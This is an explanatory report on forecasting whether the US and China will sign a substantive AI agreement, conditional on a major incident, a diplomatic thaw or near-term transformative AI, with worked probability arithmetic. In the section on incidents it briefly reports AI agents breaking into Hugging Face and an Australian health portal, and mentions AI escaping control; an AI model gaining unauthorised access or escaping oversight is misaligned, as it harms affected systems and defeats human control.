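# Conditional forecasts of an international AI agreement: after a catastrophe, after a US–China thaw, or with transformative AI a few years away

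## What is being forecast, and what existed by December 2026

An international agreement on advanced AI would commit governments to limiting the AI systems that their companies and laboratories build, or at least to letting other governments monitor the work. The United States and China matter most because their developers build the most capable systems. By early December 2026, the two countries had signed no such agreement. Forecasters estimate how likely one is by a given date, such as 2030 or 2040, and some also estimate how that likelihood would change if another event happened first.

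A *conditional forecast* is the probability of an agreement by a given date, assuming that some other event does or does not happen. The *baseline* is the probability by the same date without that assumption. Because forecasters choose different end dates, comparing their forecasts often requires converting them to an *annual rate*, the chance of an agreement in a given year if none has come before it. Statisticians call the continuous version a hazard rate.

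### What counts as an agreement

Newspapers use "agreement" for both a promise to meet again and a treaty with inspectors. A forecaster could sensibly give the promise a 90% chance and the treaty 2%, so a probability means little unless the forecaster says which outcome it refers to.

The least demanding outcome is a dialogue, in which officials meet and exchange views but promise nothing about what either side will build. American and Chinese officials held one on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report from Chinese state television. They held another in September 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the September meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue, which is wrong if Geneva counts, so whether a forecast of a dialogue was right can depend on how the question was worded. Leaders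 sometimes add a statement of principle to their talks, as the American and Chinese leaders did in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a statement is easy to make and includes no means of checking it.

A *confidence-building measure* requires somewhat more of governments. It is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notice of incidents, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. The best-known example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 more dangerous, and in June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link, which opened that August. The link, popularly called the red telephone, carried encrypted telegraph messages. War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine on defence and strategy, recounts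 that American leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election.

A measure of this kind is not arms control, even when governments sign it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, set rules for how their warships should behave when they met but did not limit how many ships either navy could build. Governments can also drop these measures without losing much. In 2023 Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European arrangement for military transparency.

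Agreements that limit or monitor what governments build or test are much harder to achieve. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans nuclear test explosions, but the US Senate voted it down in 1999 and it has never entered into force. For AI, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses a working model in which NATO members and China sign an agreement capping the computation a developer may use to train a system. Finke points out that this cap would not pause AI development, since developers would go on improving their training data and algorithms. A looser deal, under which two governments only reported their countries' largest training runs to each other, would fall into the same class because it would monitor development.

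The most demanding outcome is an agreement of this sort that is in force and includes checks on compliance. Finke's example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, whose members accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The example makes the prospects for AI look slightly better than they are, because those inspections are compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, open only the civilian sites they choose to offer, but an AI agreement would have to bind both, since they lead the field. The closer parallel is New START, the American–Russian treaty that capped both sides' deployed nuclear warheads and provided for inspections on each other's soil. It expired in February 2026.

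An ordinary treaty would be the weaker check on AI. Finke explains that a state that cheated would risk sanctions, referral to the UN Security Council and damage to its reputation. Stronger proposals would have the signatories jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt the others' development by withholding its key. Finke assumes an ordinary treaty throughout, as the more pessimistic case, and recommends letting a signatory withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. That is roughly the fastest anyone has yet built out a large data centre for frontier AI. With such short notice, the US and China could sign an agreement and one of them could leave it before 2035, so "Will the two countries sign one by 2035?" and "Will one be in force in 2035?" can have different answers.

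A *substantive agreement* includes both the United States and China and limits or monitors AI development. It counts once it is signed. Also requiring entry into force or working inspections could only lower the probability. Dialogues, statements of principle, incident hotlines and pacts among other countries alone do not count. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to unite the G20 countries around common AI safety standards at the group's summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. His "pact" would count only if Washington and Beijing both joined it and it contained limits or monitoring, and few people yet know what form he wants it to take.

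### The position in early December 2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had a dialogue on AI and had agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, but had no substantive agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' September texts, which match closely except that the White House prefers the term "super intelligence". Neither passage limits AI development. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The two sides had set another round of talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and officials expected Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

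Two announcements about AI followed the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, but neither amounts to a substantive agreement. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of their content, timing or how the two countries would apply them. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. Even if written down, it would not be a substantive agreement, because it concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit what developers can build.

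### Three suppositions

A *major AI incident* is AI-caused harm, or a near miss, that governments notice. Each forecaster sets the threshold separately, and the forecasts depend heavily on it. In Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested that a likely trigger for using the new US–China channel would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

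The event has already happened by Triolo's standard. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and another agent breached an Australian government portal for health data. There has also been at least one military near miss. CCTV News, relaying a CNN report, said American forces prepared to board a merchant ship after a chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. Anyone who thinks "a major incident" would bring agreement has to explain why these did not, or set a higher threshold.

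An incident could make agreement more likely by making the danger concrete for leaders who had ignored it, much as the Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline. It could also make agreement less likely, because a government that believes it is under attack may decide to build faster. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, therefore usefully separates deliberate attacks that use AI from accidents during AI research. Bessent already reasons this way about smaller events. He argued in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

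A *thaw* is a sustained improvement in US–China relations, shown by summits, dialogues and eased restrictions. It could give negotiators regular contact and ease each side's fear that the other will cheat, but it would not remove the rivalry. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate, because the United States is ahead in AI and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. A thaw could even hinder an agreement if leaders treat a hotline as sufficient. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself.

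A thaw is also hard to identify. Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 in Shenzhen, and in the same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. A forecaster would reach a different answer by counting summits than by counting export restrictions.

The remaining supposition is that *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives within a few years. This gives leaders stronger reasons both for and against an agreement than the other two suppositions do. Leaders who believe that the danger is real and close may accept terms they would otherwise refuse. Finke argues this from nuclear history, in which governments gave up some sovereignty by letting in international inspectors because they believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban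 missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. But the prospect of transformative AI also makes winning the AI race more attractive. According to War on the Rocks, uncertainty about AI's future military advantages and the pace of innovation are likely to make great powers reluctant to accept any constraint.

The other difficulty is that the *negotiation lag*, the time from leaders wanting an agreement to its signature, must be shorter than the time left before AI reaches *decisive capabilities*. These are capabilities strong enough that their holder no longer needs a rival's agreement, or that an agreement can no longer reduce the danger. A state whose systems could disable its rival's defences would have little reason to bargain, and a treaty signed after an AI system had escaped everyone's control would not help recapture it. Decisive capabilities need not arrive at the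 same time as transformative AI. A breakthrough in cyberwarfare might give one side a decisive advantage years before AI has changed factories or offices much.

Finke assumes that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that what each side wants from an agreement may depend heavily on that gap. The time available for negotiation starts when enough powerful people take the risk seriously, not when the technology appears. The analyst Oliver Guest calls this a *risk awareness moment*, the point after which concern about extreme AI risk makes extreme measures possible, though not inevitable.

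### Who makes the forecasts

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and enter a probability. The site combines the entries into a community forecast. Each question has written criteria for deciding the answer, which helps a lot when a question depends on what counts as an "agreement". But people choose whether to take part and which questions to answer, so the forecast on an obscure question may come from only a few dozen people.

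The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit research group, works with selected panels instead. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts questions about AI to a standing group of specialists and compares their answers with those of superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate. Because the group is standing, researchers can see whether the same people change their minds. But someone who understands AI training runs well may know very little about how the US Senate approves treaties.

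Workshops bring together a smaller group, often officials and researchers, to discuss a scenario and sometimes estimate probabilities. Participants can examine how one event would lead to another, which a survey rarely allows. But they also hear one another's views before answering, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people who answered independently.

Individual analysts supply much of the rest, and many give no numbers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Voice of America in a comment about military AI that lethal AI mistakes would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". This is loosely a conditional forecast, since it ties a change of policy to a disaster, but it has no date or probability, and reconsidering policy falls well short of signing an agreement.

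Very few forecasters have estimated the chance of a substantive agreement given a major incident, a US–China thaw, or transformative AI being a few years away. Most of the evidence is partial: baselines that assume none of these events, forecasts about neighbouring questions, the record of earlier treaties, and judgements like Liao's. Getting a conditional probability from it takes arithmetic and assumptions, and people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about the assumptions.

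## How a supposition changes a forecast

### The baselines

The most direct baseline is the community forecast on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which counts only treaties that control or monitor AI development. In July 2025 the forecast was 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. Each date means the start of the year, since the option for 2025 closed on 1 January 2025 with the answer no, so the 19% is the chance of a treaty by the end of 2029.

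The forecasts have changed over time. In October 2024 Metaculus showed 20%, 30% and 37% for the same dates. By August 2025 the forecasts for 2030 and 2035 had fallen to 16% and 25%, according to *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus page that gathers related questions. They were unchanged in October 2025.

A nearly identical Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed*, requires only signatures. In January 2025, its 19 forecasters gave 35% for 2030, 59% for 2035 and 71% for 2040. By August 2025, with 26 forecasters, the figures had fallen to 26%, 40% and 50%. A substantive agreement counts once it is signed, so this question matches it more closely than the other one does.

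Some gap between the two forecasts makes sense, because a country becomes a party only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. The test-ban treaty never entered into force. Dividing 16% by 26% gives about a 62% chance that, if both countries sign before 2030, both will be parties by then. That looks too high, because two-thirds of the US senators voting must approve a treaty. More likely, the 22 people behind one number and the 26 behind the other were not thinking about the difference between signing and becoming a party.

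The newest and lowest figure comes from Metaculus, which in June 2026 gave a 9% chance that the US and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. It is based on 144 forecasters, several times as many as either treaty question had. But the deadline is a year earlier, and a deal under which the governments only monitored each other's training runs might not count as a limit. The figure also predates the September dialogue and the Shenzhen summit.

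Small changes in a question's wording can affect a forecast more than years of news. In July 2026, Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety be established* stood at 35%, nearly four times the forecast for a US–China agreement by the same deadline. The organisation question requires only three G7 countries to take part, so China can stay out, and the organisation doesn't have to limit anything. Forecasters gave only 5% to Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), which has a 2031 deadline.

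Forecasts are noisier when few people take part. Metaculus reports roughly the median forecast and gives recent entries more weight, so a few newcomers can move a small question a long way. The signature question gained seven forecasters while its 2035 figure fell from 59% to 40%. Seven doubters could produce most of that fall even if none of the original 19 changed their minds. The problem is worse on Manifold's play-money market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development by EOY 2033*, which only nine people had traded on as of March 2026. Its price at the time implied a 23% chance of a halt with serious enforcement, which is much harder to negotiate than monitoring.

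The forecasts for different dates on the same question may also come from different people. Metaculus treats the treaty question as a group, so a forecaster can answer for 2030 and skip 2040. *Metaculus introduces multiple choice questions* describes a later format that requires the answers to add up to 100%, but the treaty questions do not use it.

### From deadlines to annual rates

The first step in calculating an annual rate is to find the chance of *no* treaty by each date. On the July 2025 figures, that chance is 81% by 2030, 70% by 2035 and 60% by 2040.

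- **July 2025 to the start of 2030** is about 4.5 years. If the chance of getting through one year without a treaty is the same each year, it must be 0.81^(1/4.5) = 0.954. The annual rate is therefore 4.6%. (The continuous version, −ln(0.81)/4.5, gives 4.7%.)
- **2030 to 2035:** of the cases with no treaty by 2030, a fraction 0.70/0.81 = 0.864 still have none by 2035. Over five years that gives 0.864^(1/5) = 0.971, or 2.9% a year.
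- **2035 to 2040:** 0.60/0.70 = 0.857, and 0.857^(1/5) = 0.970, or 3.0% a year.

Spreading the 11 percentage points between 2030 and 2035 evenly over five years gives 2.2% a year. That is too low, because a first treaty can only arrive in those years if none has arrived already.

The same calculation works for every version of the two treaty questions:

| Question and date of forecast | Annual rate to 2030 | 2030 to 2035 | 2035 to 2040 |
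|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty, October 2024 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Party to a treaty, July 2025 | 4.6% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Party to a treaty, August 2025 | 3.9% | 2.2% | not shown |
| Treaty signed, January 2025 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| Treaty signed, August 2025 | 6.6% | 4.1% | 3.6% |

The June 2026 forecast of 9% before 2029 covers about two and a half years, which is equivalent to 3.7% a year. If that rate held, the chance of an agreement would reach about 12% by 2030 and 27% by 2035. The forecasts since August 2025 put the annual chance over the next few years at roughly 4 to 7%, depending on what each one requires to happen.

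In four of the five rows, the rate is highest before 2030. Forecasters seem to think an agreement will be easier to reach in the late 2020s than afterwards, perhaps because one side will pull ahead or AI will become too valuable to restrain.

But the annual rate can also fall even if no window of opportunity is closing. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether the governments are willing to reach a treaty. She gives a one-in-five chance that they are willing, in which case the chance of a treaty is 20% a year, and a four-in-five chance that they are unwilling, in which case it is 2% a year. Neither rate changes over time. Starting from July 2025, her forecasts would be about 20% for 2030, 32% for 2035 and 40% for 2040, almost exactly the Metaculus curve. Her overall annual rate falls because each year without a treaty is evidence that the governments are unwilling. Which explanation is right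 matters a great deal to someone planning a negotiation, but it can't be determined from the curve.

The rate also shows no clear surge around the time forecasters expect the technology to mature. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters estimated that a "weakly general" AI system would arrive in June 2028 and one meeting a more demanding definition of general AI in February 2033. If treaty forecasters thought that the approach of general AI would push governments into a deal, we might expect the rate to rise in the early 2030s. Only the January 2025 signature forecast, made by 19 people, rises slightly then. The AGI dates come from crowds of more than 1,700, so the two groups may not agree on when the technology is coming.

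### Checking a conditional forecast against its baseline

Suppose that A is an agreement by 2035, and D is an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people before 2035 and before any agreement. P(A|D) is the probability of an agreement given the disaster. The *law of total probability* ties it to the baseline:

P(A) = P(A|D) × P(D) + P(A|not D) × P(not D)

In words, the baseline is an average of the forecast with the disaster and the forecast without it, and each counts in proportion to how likely that case is. Say that a forecaster puts the disaster at 30%, an agreement after it at 60%, and an agreement without it at 10%. Her baseline has to be 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 25%, which happens to be the August 2025 Metaculus figure for 2035. (Dividing the 18 points in the disaster term by the 25 gives the share of agreement that comes by way of disaster.)

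People often break this rule without noticing. Someone might accept the 25% baseline, put the chance of a disaster at 50%, and put the chance that governments would agree after one at 70%. These estimates cannot all be right, because the last two imply a baseline of at least 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, even if an agreement were impossible without a disaster. More generally, P(A|D) cannot exceed P(A) divided by P(D), so anyone who thinks a disaster is likely but has a low baseline must also think that a disaster would probably not lead to an agreement.

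The baseline must also lie between the two conditional forecasts. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion, which the community thought 56% likely if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market and 44% likely if it did not. Anyone who accepted both numbers and still put the overall chance at 30% had made a mistake. By the same rule, if a disaster would raise the odds of an agreement, its absence must lower them. Advocates who say a catastrophe would change everything rarely mention the second effect. The forecaster with the 25% baseline should lower that estimate towards 10% as 2035 approaches without a disaster.

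A mismatch in a group's numbers is weaker evidence of a mistake than a mismatch in one person's. Suppose one forecaster thinks a disaster is 80% likely, an agreement after one 60% likely, and an agreement without one 10% likely. His baseline is 50%. A colleague gives 20%, 20% and 10%, for a baseline of 12%. Both are consistent, and their average baseline is 31%. But putting their average conditional forecasts and their average chance of disaster into the formula gives 25%. The discrepancy can be much larger when the baseline comes from one website and the conditional forecast from a different group.

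The order of events also matters. If D meant only "a disaster before 2035", it would include disasters that happened after the agreement was signed, which could not have helped bring it about. Many published questions don't specify the order.

### Why a conditional forecast is not the effect of the event

Even if agreement is much more likely given a disaster than without one, the disaster would not necessarily cause the agreement. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, discusses a similar case in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. Suppose forecasters think a nuclear launch is more likely if NATO declares a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The no-fly zone might provoke the launch. Or aggressive NATO leaders might both declare no-fly zones and send tanks that clash with Russian ones, and that clash might lead to the launch. The conditional probabilities would be the same in both cases.

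AI capability is the obvious common cause of both a disaster and an agreement. Suppose that disasters don't affect anyone's decisions, and that there is an even chance AI becomes extremely capable before 2030. If it does, a disaster is 60% likely and an agreement by 2035 is 40% likely, because leaders can see what the systems do. If it doesn't, each is 10% likely. AI is then extremely capable in 86% of the cases with a disaster, and the chance of an agreement across those cases is 36%. In the cases without a disaster, it is 19%. An agreement is almost twice as likely in the cases with a disaster, even though disasters have no effect on decisions in this example.

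The bias can also run the other way. A disaster is more likely when governments have been careless about AI or have been racing each other, and such governments are less likely to agree to a treaty. A forecaster who learned only that a disaster had happened might therefore lower her forecast, even if the shock itself made leaders more willing to talk.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* distinguishes between observing an event and causing it. If event A has a 90% chance given event B, that is the chance of A after we *observe* B, but the chance may be very different if somebody *causes* B. For disasters, people often want the forecast based on observation. A foreign ministry planning for the week after a catastrophe needs to know how likely an agreement would be then, given everything the catastrophe has revealed about the technology. The distinction matters much more for a thaw, because governments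 can choose to hold summits and lift restrictions. Leaders who already want an AI deal will tend to hold more summits, so an agreement may be likely given a thaw even if extra summits would achieve nothing.

An experimenter would solve this by choosing at random which years get the summits and comparing the results. Nobody can randomise great-power relations, let alone catastrophes, but a forecaster can ask about the common cause as well. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives the method for an example in which the overthrow of Kim Jong-Un confounds the link between a US election and a nuclear attack. To apply it to AI, a forecaster would estimate the chance of agreement after a disaster twice, once supposing extremely capable AI and once supposing ordinary progress. She would then weight the two estimates by the overall probability of each level of capability, rather than its probability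 given a disaster. In the worked example, this gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 25%, which correctly matches the baseline because the disaster has no effect.

Besides capability, the common causes include who governs in Washington and Beijing and the size of the gap between the two countries' AI companies. Ten such factors with two settings each make 1,024 combinations, which is too many to forecast separately when only 22 people answered the simplest treaty question.

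### Forecasts that nobody can score

Metaculus has a standard format for conditional forecasts, the *conditional pair*. It joins a parent question, such as whether a disaster happens, to a child question, such as whether countries reach an agreement. Forecasters estimate the probability of an agreement both with and without the disaster. When the parent question closes, Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition was met and annuls the other, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

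One such pair asked when AI systems would be capable of developing AI software, depending on whether the US restricted computing power before 2026. Its 12 forecasters expected July 2028 with restrictions and April 2027 without them. The US did not impose the restrictions, so Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast. Whether restrictions would really have bought about 15 months is a question on which those forecasters will never be right or wrong. (Half of a pair about a US–China AI treaty and a TikTok ban met the same end.)

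The rule is fair, but it leaves little evidence of how accurate forecasters are about unlikely but important events. If forecasters are right that a disaster is 10% likely, Metaculus will annul their forecast of what follows it nine times in ten, so a track record would take many disasters to build. The prospect of annulment also gives forecasters less reason to try. In the discussion under *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, one commenter points out that a trader has little reason to correct a mispriced market they expect never to pay out. So a forecast that depends on an unlikely event may have had almost no scrutiny, even when it appears on the same page as one that dozens of people have argued over.

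One way to score forecasts whose condition is never met is to reward forecasters for predicting each other. Under *reciprocal scoring*, separate panels of accurate forecasters try to guess one another's answers, on the theory that the best guess about a careful panel's answer is the right answer. The method also works for causal effects, and researchers have tried it on the effects of Covid-19 policies. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends it for questions with slow or no feedback, and also suggests scoring how well people predict which questions others will find informative. The weakness is that panels can score well even if they all share the same mistaken view, for example of how Beijing would react to a catastrophe.

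The Forecasting Research Institute has used a different method, *conditional trees*, which are diagrams in which each event splits the forecast into a branch where it happens and one where it does not. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried the method on the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which earlier events would most change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions with written criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction.

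The team ranked the questions by *value of information*, the change in belief that a forecaster expects from learning the answer. By this measure, a supposition that would change the forecast modestly but may well come true deserves more attention than one that would change it greatly but almost certainly won't come true. If the baseline probability of an agreement is 25%, learning whether an event with a 1% chance has happened, when it would raise the forecast to 75%, moves the forecast by about one point on average, counting the small drop if it hasn't. Learning the outcome of an event with an even chance, after which the forecast would be either 35% or 15%, moves it by ten points.

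Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as heavily used AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would both cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response from the authorities. It reached 6.34% of the maximum possible score, against 0.13% for an existing question about restrictions on computing power. Eight people is a very small sample, and even the best question left most of the uncertainty unresolved. Still, the result suggests that asking about a disaster together with the response to it is more informative than asking about the disaster alone.

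The same interview method used for extinction could ask what would change an expert's forecast of a substantive agreement by 2035. Because the same people estimate the chance of each event and give forecasts both with and without it, their numbers can be checked against the total-probability formula. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest following up from 2030, as questions begin to resolve, to see whether forecasters change their minds by as much as they had predicted. Forecasts whose conditions never occurred still couldn't be scored, but following up would test the assumption that people's conditional forecasts describe their own thinking.

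### Whether the numbers are reliable enough to use

A more basic objection is that nobody should base policy on such probabilities at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues this about forecasts of human extinction, and much of its argument seems to apply here too. A forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic by pointing to how often similar things have happened, as a car insurer does. Or she can derive it from a trusted model, as astronomers do when they extend the pattern of small asteroid impacts to large ones. Extinction by AI has no similar cases and no such model, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ wildly. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at or very near zero.

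A good track record would not help much either, according to the essay, because scores barely change when a forecaster overestimates the risk of rare events. If one forecaster always gave the true probability and another did the same but never went below 1%, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under a common scoring rule. The essay also argues that governments owe the public an explanation when they impose burdens, and that citing a forecast of 10% does not provide one.

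The best reply is that forecasting an agreement between governments is very different from forecasting the end of humanity. States often negotiate, sign, stall and withdraw, so there are past cases to count, though people will disagree about which are relevant. Even the essay accepts that track records have been "invaluable" in geopolitics. It quotes Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, on how a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but could still be treated as another failed negotiation or another withdrawal from an international agreement. The estimates for an AI treaty mostly run from about 10% to 50%, well outside the range where scoring stops working. Some of the forecasts can also be checked fairly soon, such as the 9% forecast, which closes at the end of 2028.

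The political argument is also somewhat weaker here, because it concerns policies that restrict people based on a guess. Drafting a treaty or training inspectors restricts nobody, and could be worth the money whether the chance of an agreement is 9% or 40%. A government would need a far better justification for giving up a lead in AI because it expected an agreement.

This reply works well for the baseline and fairly well for a thaw, but it is much weaker for the other two suppositions. There are many past treaties, but there has been no large-scale AI catastrophe and no year in which transformative AI was known to be close. For these two suppositions, forecasters must therefore answer a familiar question, whether governments will agree, under conditions nobody has experienced. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* ranks elections in the middle for predictability and the social effects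 of new technology at the bottom, where experts dispute the causes as well as the odds. It proposes using conditional questions to draw out people's models of how events connect. Two analysts may share a 25% baseline even though one thinks an agreement depends entirely on a disaster and the other thinks disasters are irrelevant. They would disagree about what to do next, and asking only for their baselines would hide that disagreement.

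Even with good questions, the margins of error are wide. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked forecasters and subject experts how likely a US government-led project was to build and acquire a particular kind of advanced AI system. IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* reports an average estimate of 28% among forecasters and 40% among experts. Participants' 90% confidence intervals ran on average from 11% to 61%. That question involved only one government's decisions, so a forecast of what two rival governments would sign after a catastrophe is unlikely to have a narrower range.

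## If a major AI incident occurs

### The 2023 workshop

In 2023, Metaculus ran a two-day workshop that made an early attempt to quantify how an AI incident would affect policy. Its partner was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had recently published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. About 20 forecasters and specialists took part, and an average of five or six answered each question. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*, reports their median answers and warns readers not to treat them as authoritative.

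Participants gave a 16% chance that the US and China would sign a substantive treaty by 2030, requiring each to be open with the other about large training runs. They gave an 80% chance to a "moderate" AI catastrophe by the same date. They also thought the US was more likely to restrict the computing power used in training runs by 2025 if such a catastrophe came first (30% versus 10%). They usually explained that a *warning shot*, a limited disaster that reveals a larger danger, would win support for policies that politicians had considered too extreme to discuss. The US imposed no such restriction, but participants had thought one unlikely either way, so the outcome is weak evidence about their judgement.

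Aldred gives no such pair of numbers for the treaty, but the other two figures limit what they could have been. If a catastrophe is 80% likely and a treaty 16% likely, the chance of a treaty given a catastrophe cannot exceed 0.16/0.80 = 20%. Suppose a catastrophe tripled the chance of a treaty, as it did for the computing restriction. The chances would then be about 18% with a catastrophe and 6% without. Tripling sounds like a great deal, but a diplomat who started at 16% would raise her forecast by only two or three points when the catastrophe came. (Different people may have answered the two questions, so perhaps nobody at the workshop held all of these beliefs at once.)

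The ceiling is low because the participants defined a catastrophe so broadly. They counted any disaster, or several within 30 days, that led a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to publicly express concern. The official could be a head of state or any cabinet member from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The definition sets no minimum for deaths or damage. If an AI system caused a bank's computers to fail for a day and a British cabinet minister publicly called it worrying, the failure would qualify as long as it counted as a "disaster". An event that minor will probably happen, but it probably won't lead two rivals to sign a treaty.

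In the workshop's own story of an incident leading to a treaty, the treaty depends on much more than the incident. Terrorists in 2026 use a language model to blackmail politicians in five countries, partly with faked audio and video. Several politicians kill themselves and there is an assassination. The US then leads the world towards a ban on training runs above about 10^28 operations. China resists at first but gives in because its access to AI chips depends on joining. China is also at least five years behind the US in the story, whereas Finke's working assumption is that the gap today is about seven months. With a gap that small, China has much less reason to accept the American terms, however shocking the incident.

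### How bad an incident?

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

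Experts and superforecasters also said when they would expect the event if it happened at all. Both groups gave even odds that it would come by 2035 and one in four that it would come by 2031. Multiplying through gives about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters by 2031, and 31% and 35% by 2035. (The institute's sentence about 2031 could also mean a plain 25%, which would not change much below.)

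Another forecast, Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, has a similar deadline but a lower threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An older copy of the page shows a 75% probability from 135 forecasters.

| What has to happen | Deadline | Probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster that draws a statement of concern from a senior official of a permanent Security Council member | 2030 | 80% | 2023 workshop |
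| An AI malfunction that causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 75% | Metaculus |
| An AI-driven event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | About 16% to 18% | LEAP experts and superforecasters |
| An AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 2% | 2023 workshop |
| The same, with slow or rapid AI progress | 2030 | 0.08% or 1% | LEAP experts |

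The gap between Metaculus's 75% and LEAP's 16% is odd, because LEAP's threshold for deaths is lower. Either the Metaculus forecasters were mostly thinking of a software failure that costs a billion dollars and kills few people, or they are much more pessimistic than the LEAP panel. If they had such failures in mind, their forecast has little bearing on a treaty, because companies lose a billion dollars without heads of government meeting about it.

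With LEAP's threshold, the forecasts allow an incident to have a much larger effect. The experts gave a 31% chance of such an incident by 2035, and the August 2025 Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty by then. Someone who accepts both forecasts and thinks a treaty has a 20% chance without an incident must put it at 36% with one. If she puts the chance without an incident at 10%, she must put it at 58% with one. The forecasts are consistent with either view, so they cannot establish how much a serious incident would raise the chance of a treaty.

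Larger disasters should make governments more likely to act, but forecasters doubt that the response would be sufficient. The latest forecast on Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), from 34 people, is a 78% chance that the policy response to such a disaster would be insufficient. An earlier copy of the forecast had 75% from 23 people, and Metaculus also showed 69% from 22, so the number can move six points when one person joins or a few change their minds.

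The question closely resembles one that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for their study of extinction risk, and may come from it. In their version, AI kills more than a million people within a year without anyone in control intending it. The response counts as ineffectual if, within two years, a panel of experts judges that it has cut the risk of a repeat over the next three years by less than 10%. If the Metaculus forecasters had this low standard in mind, they expect the world to fail to cut the risk by even 10%.

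Their 78% does not imply a 22% chance of an agreement, though, because the US and China could sign a treaty that the panel considered useless, or each could reduce the danger at home without signing anything. Forecasters may also expect less of governments that had been careless enough, as a disaster on this scale would suggest, to let one happen.

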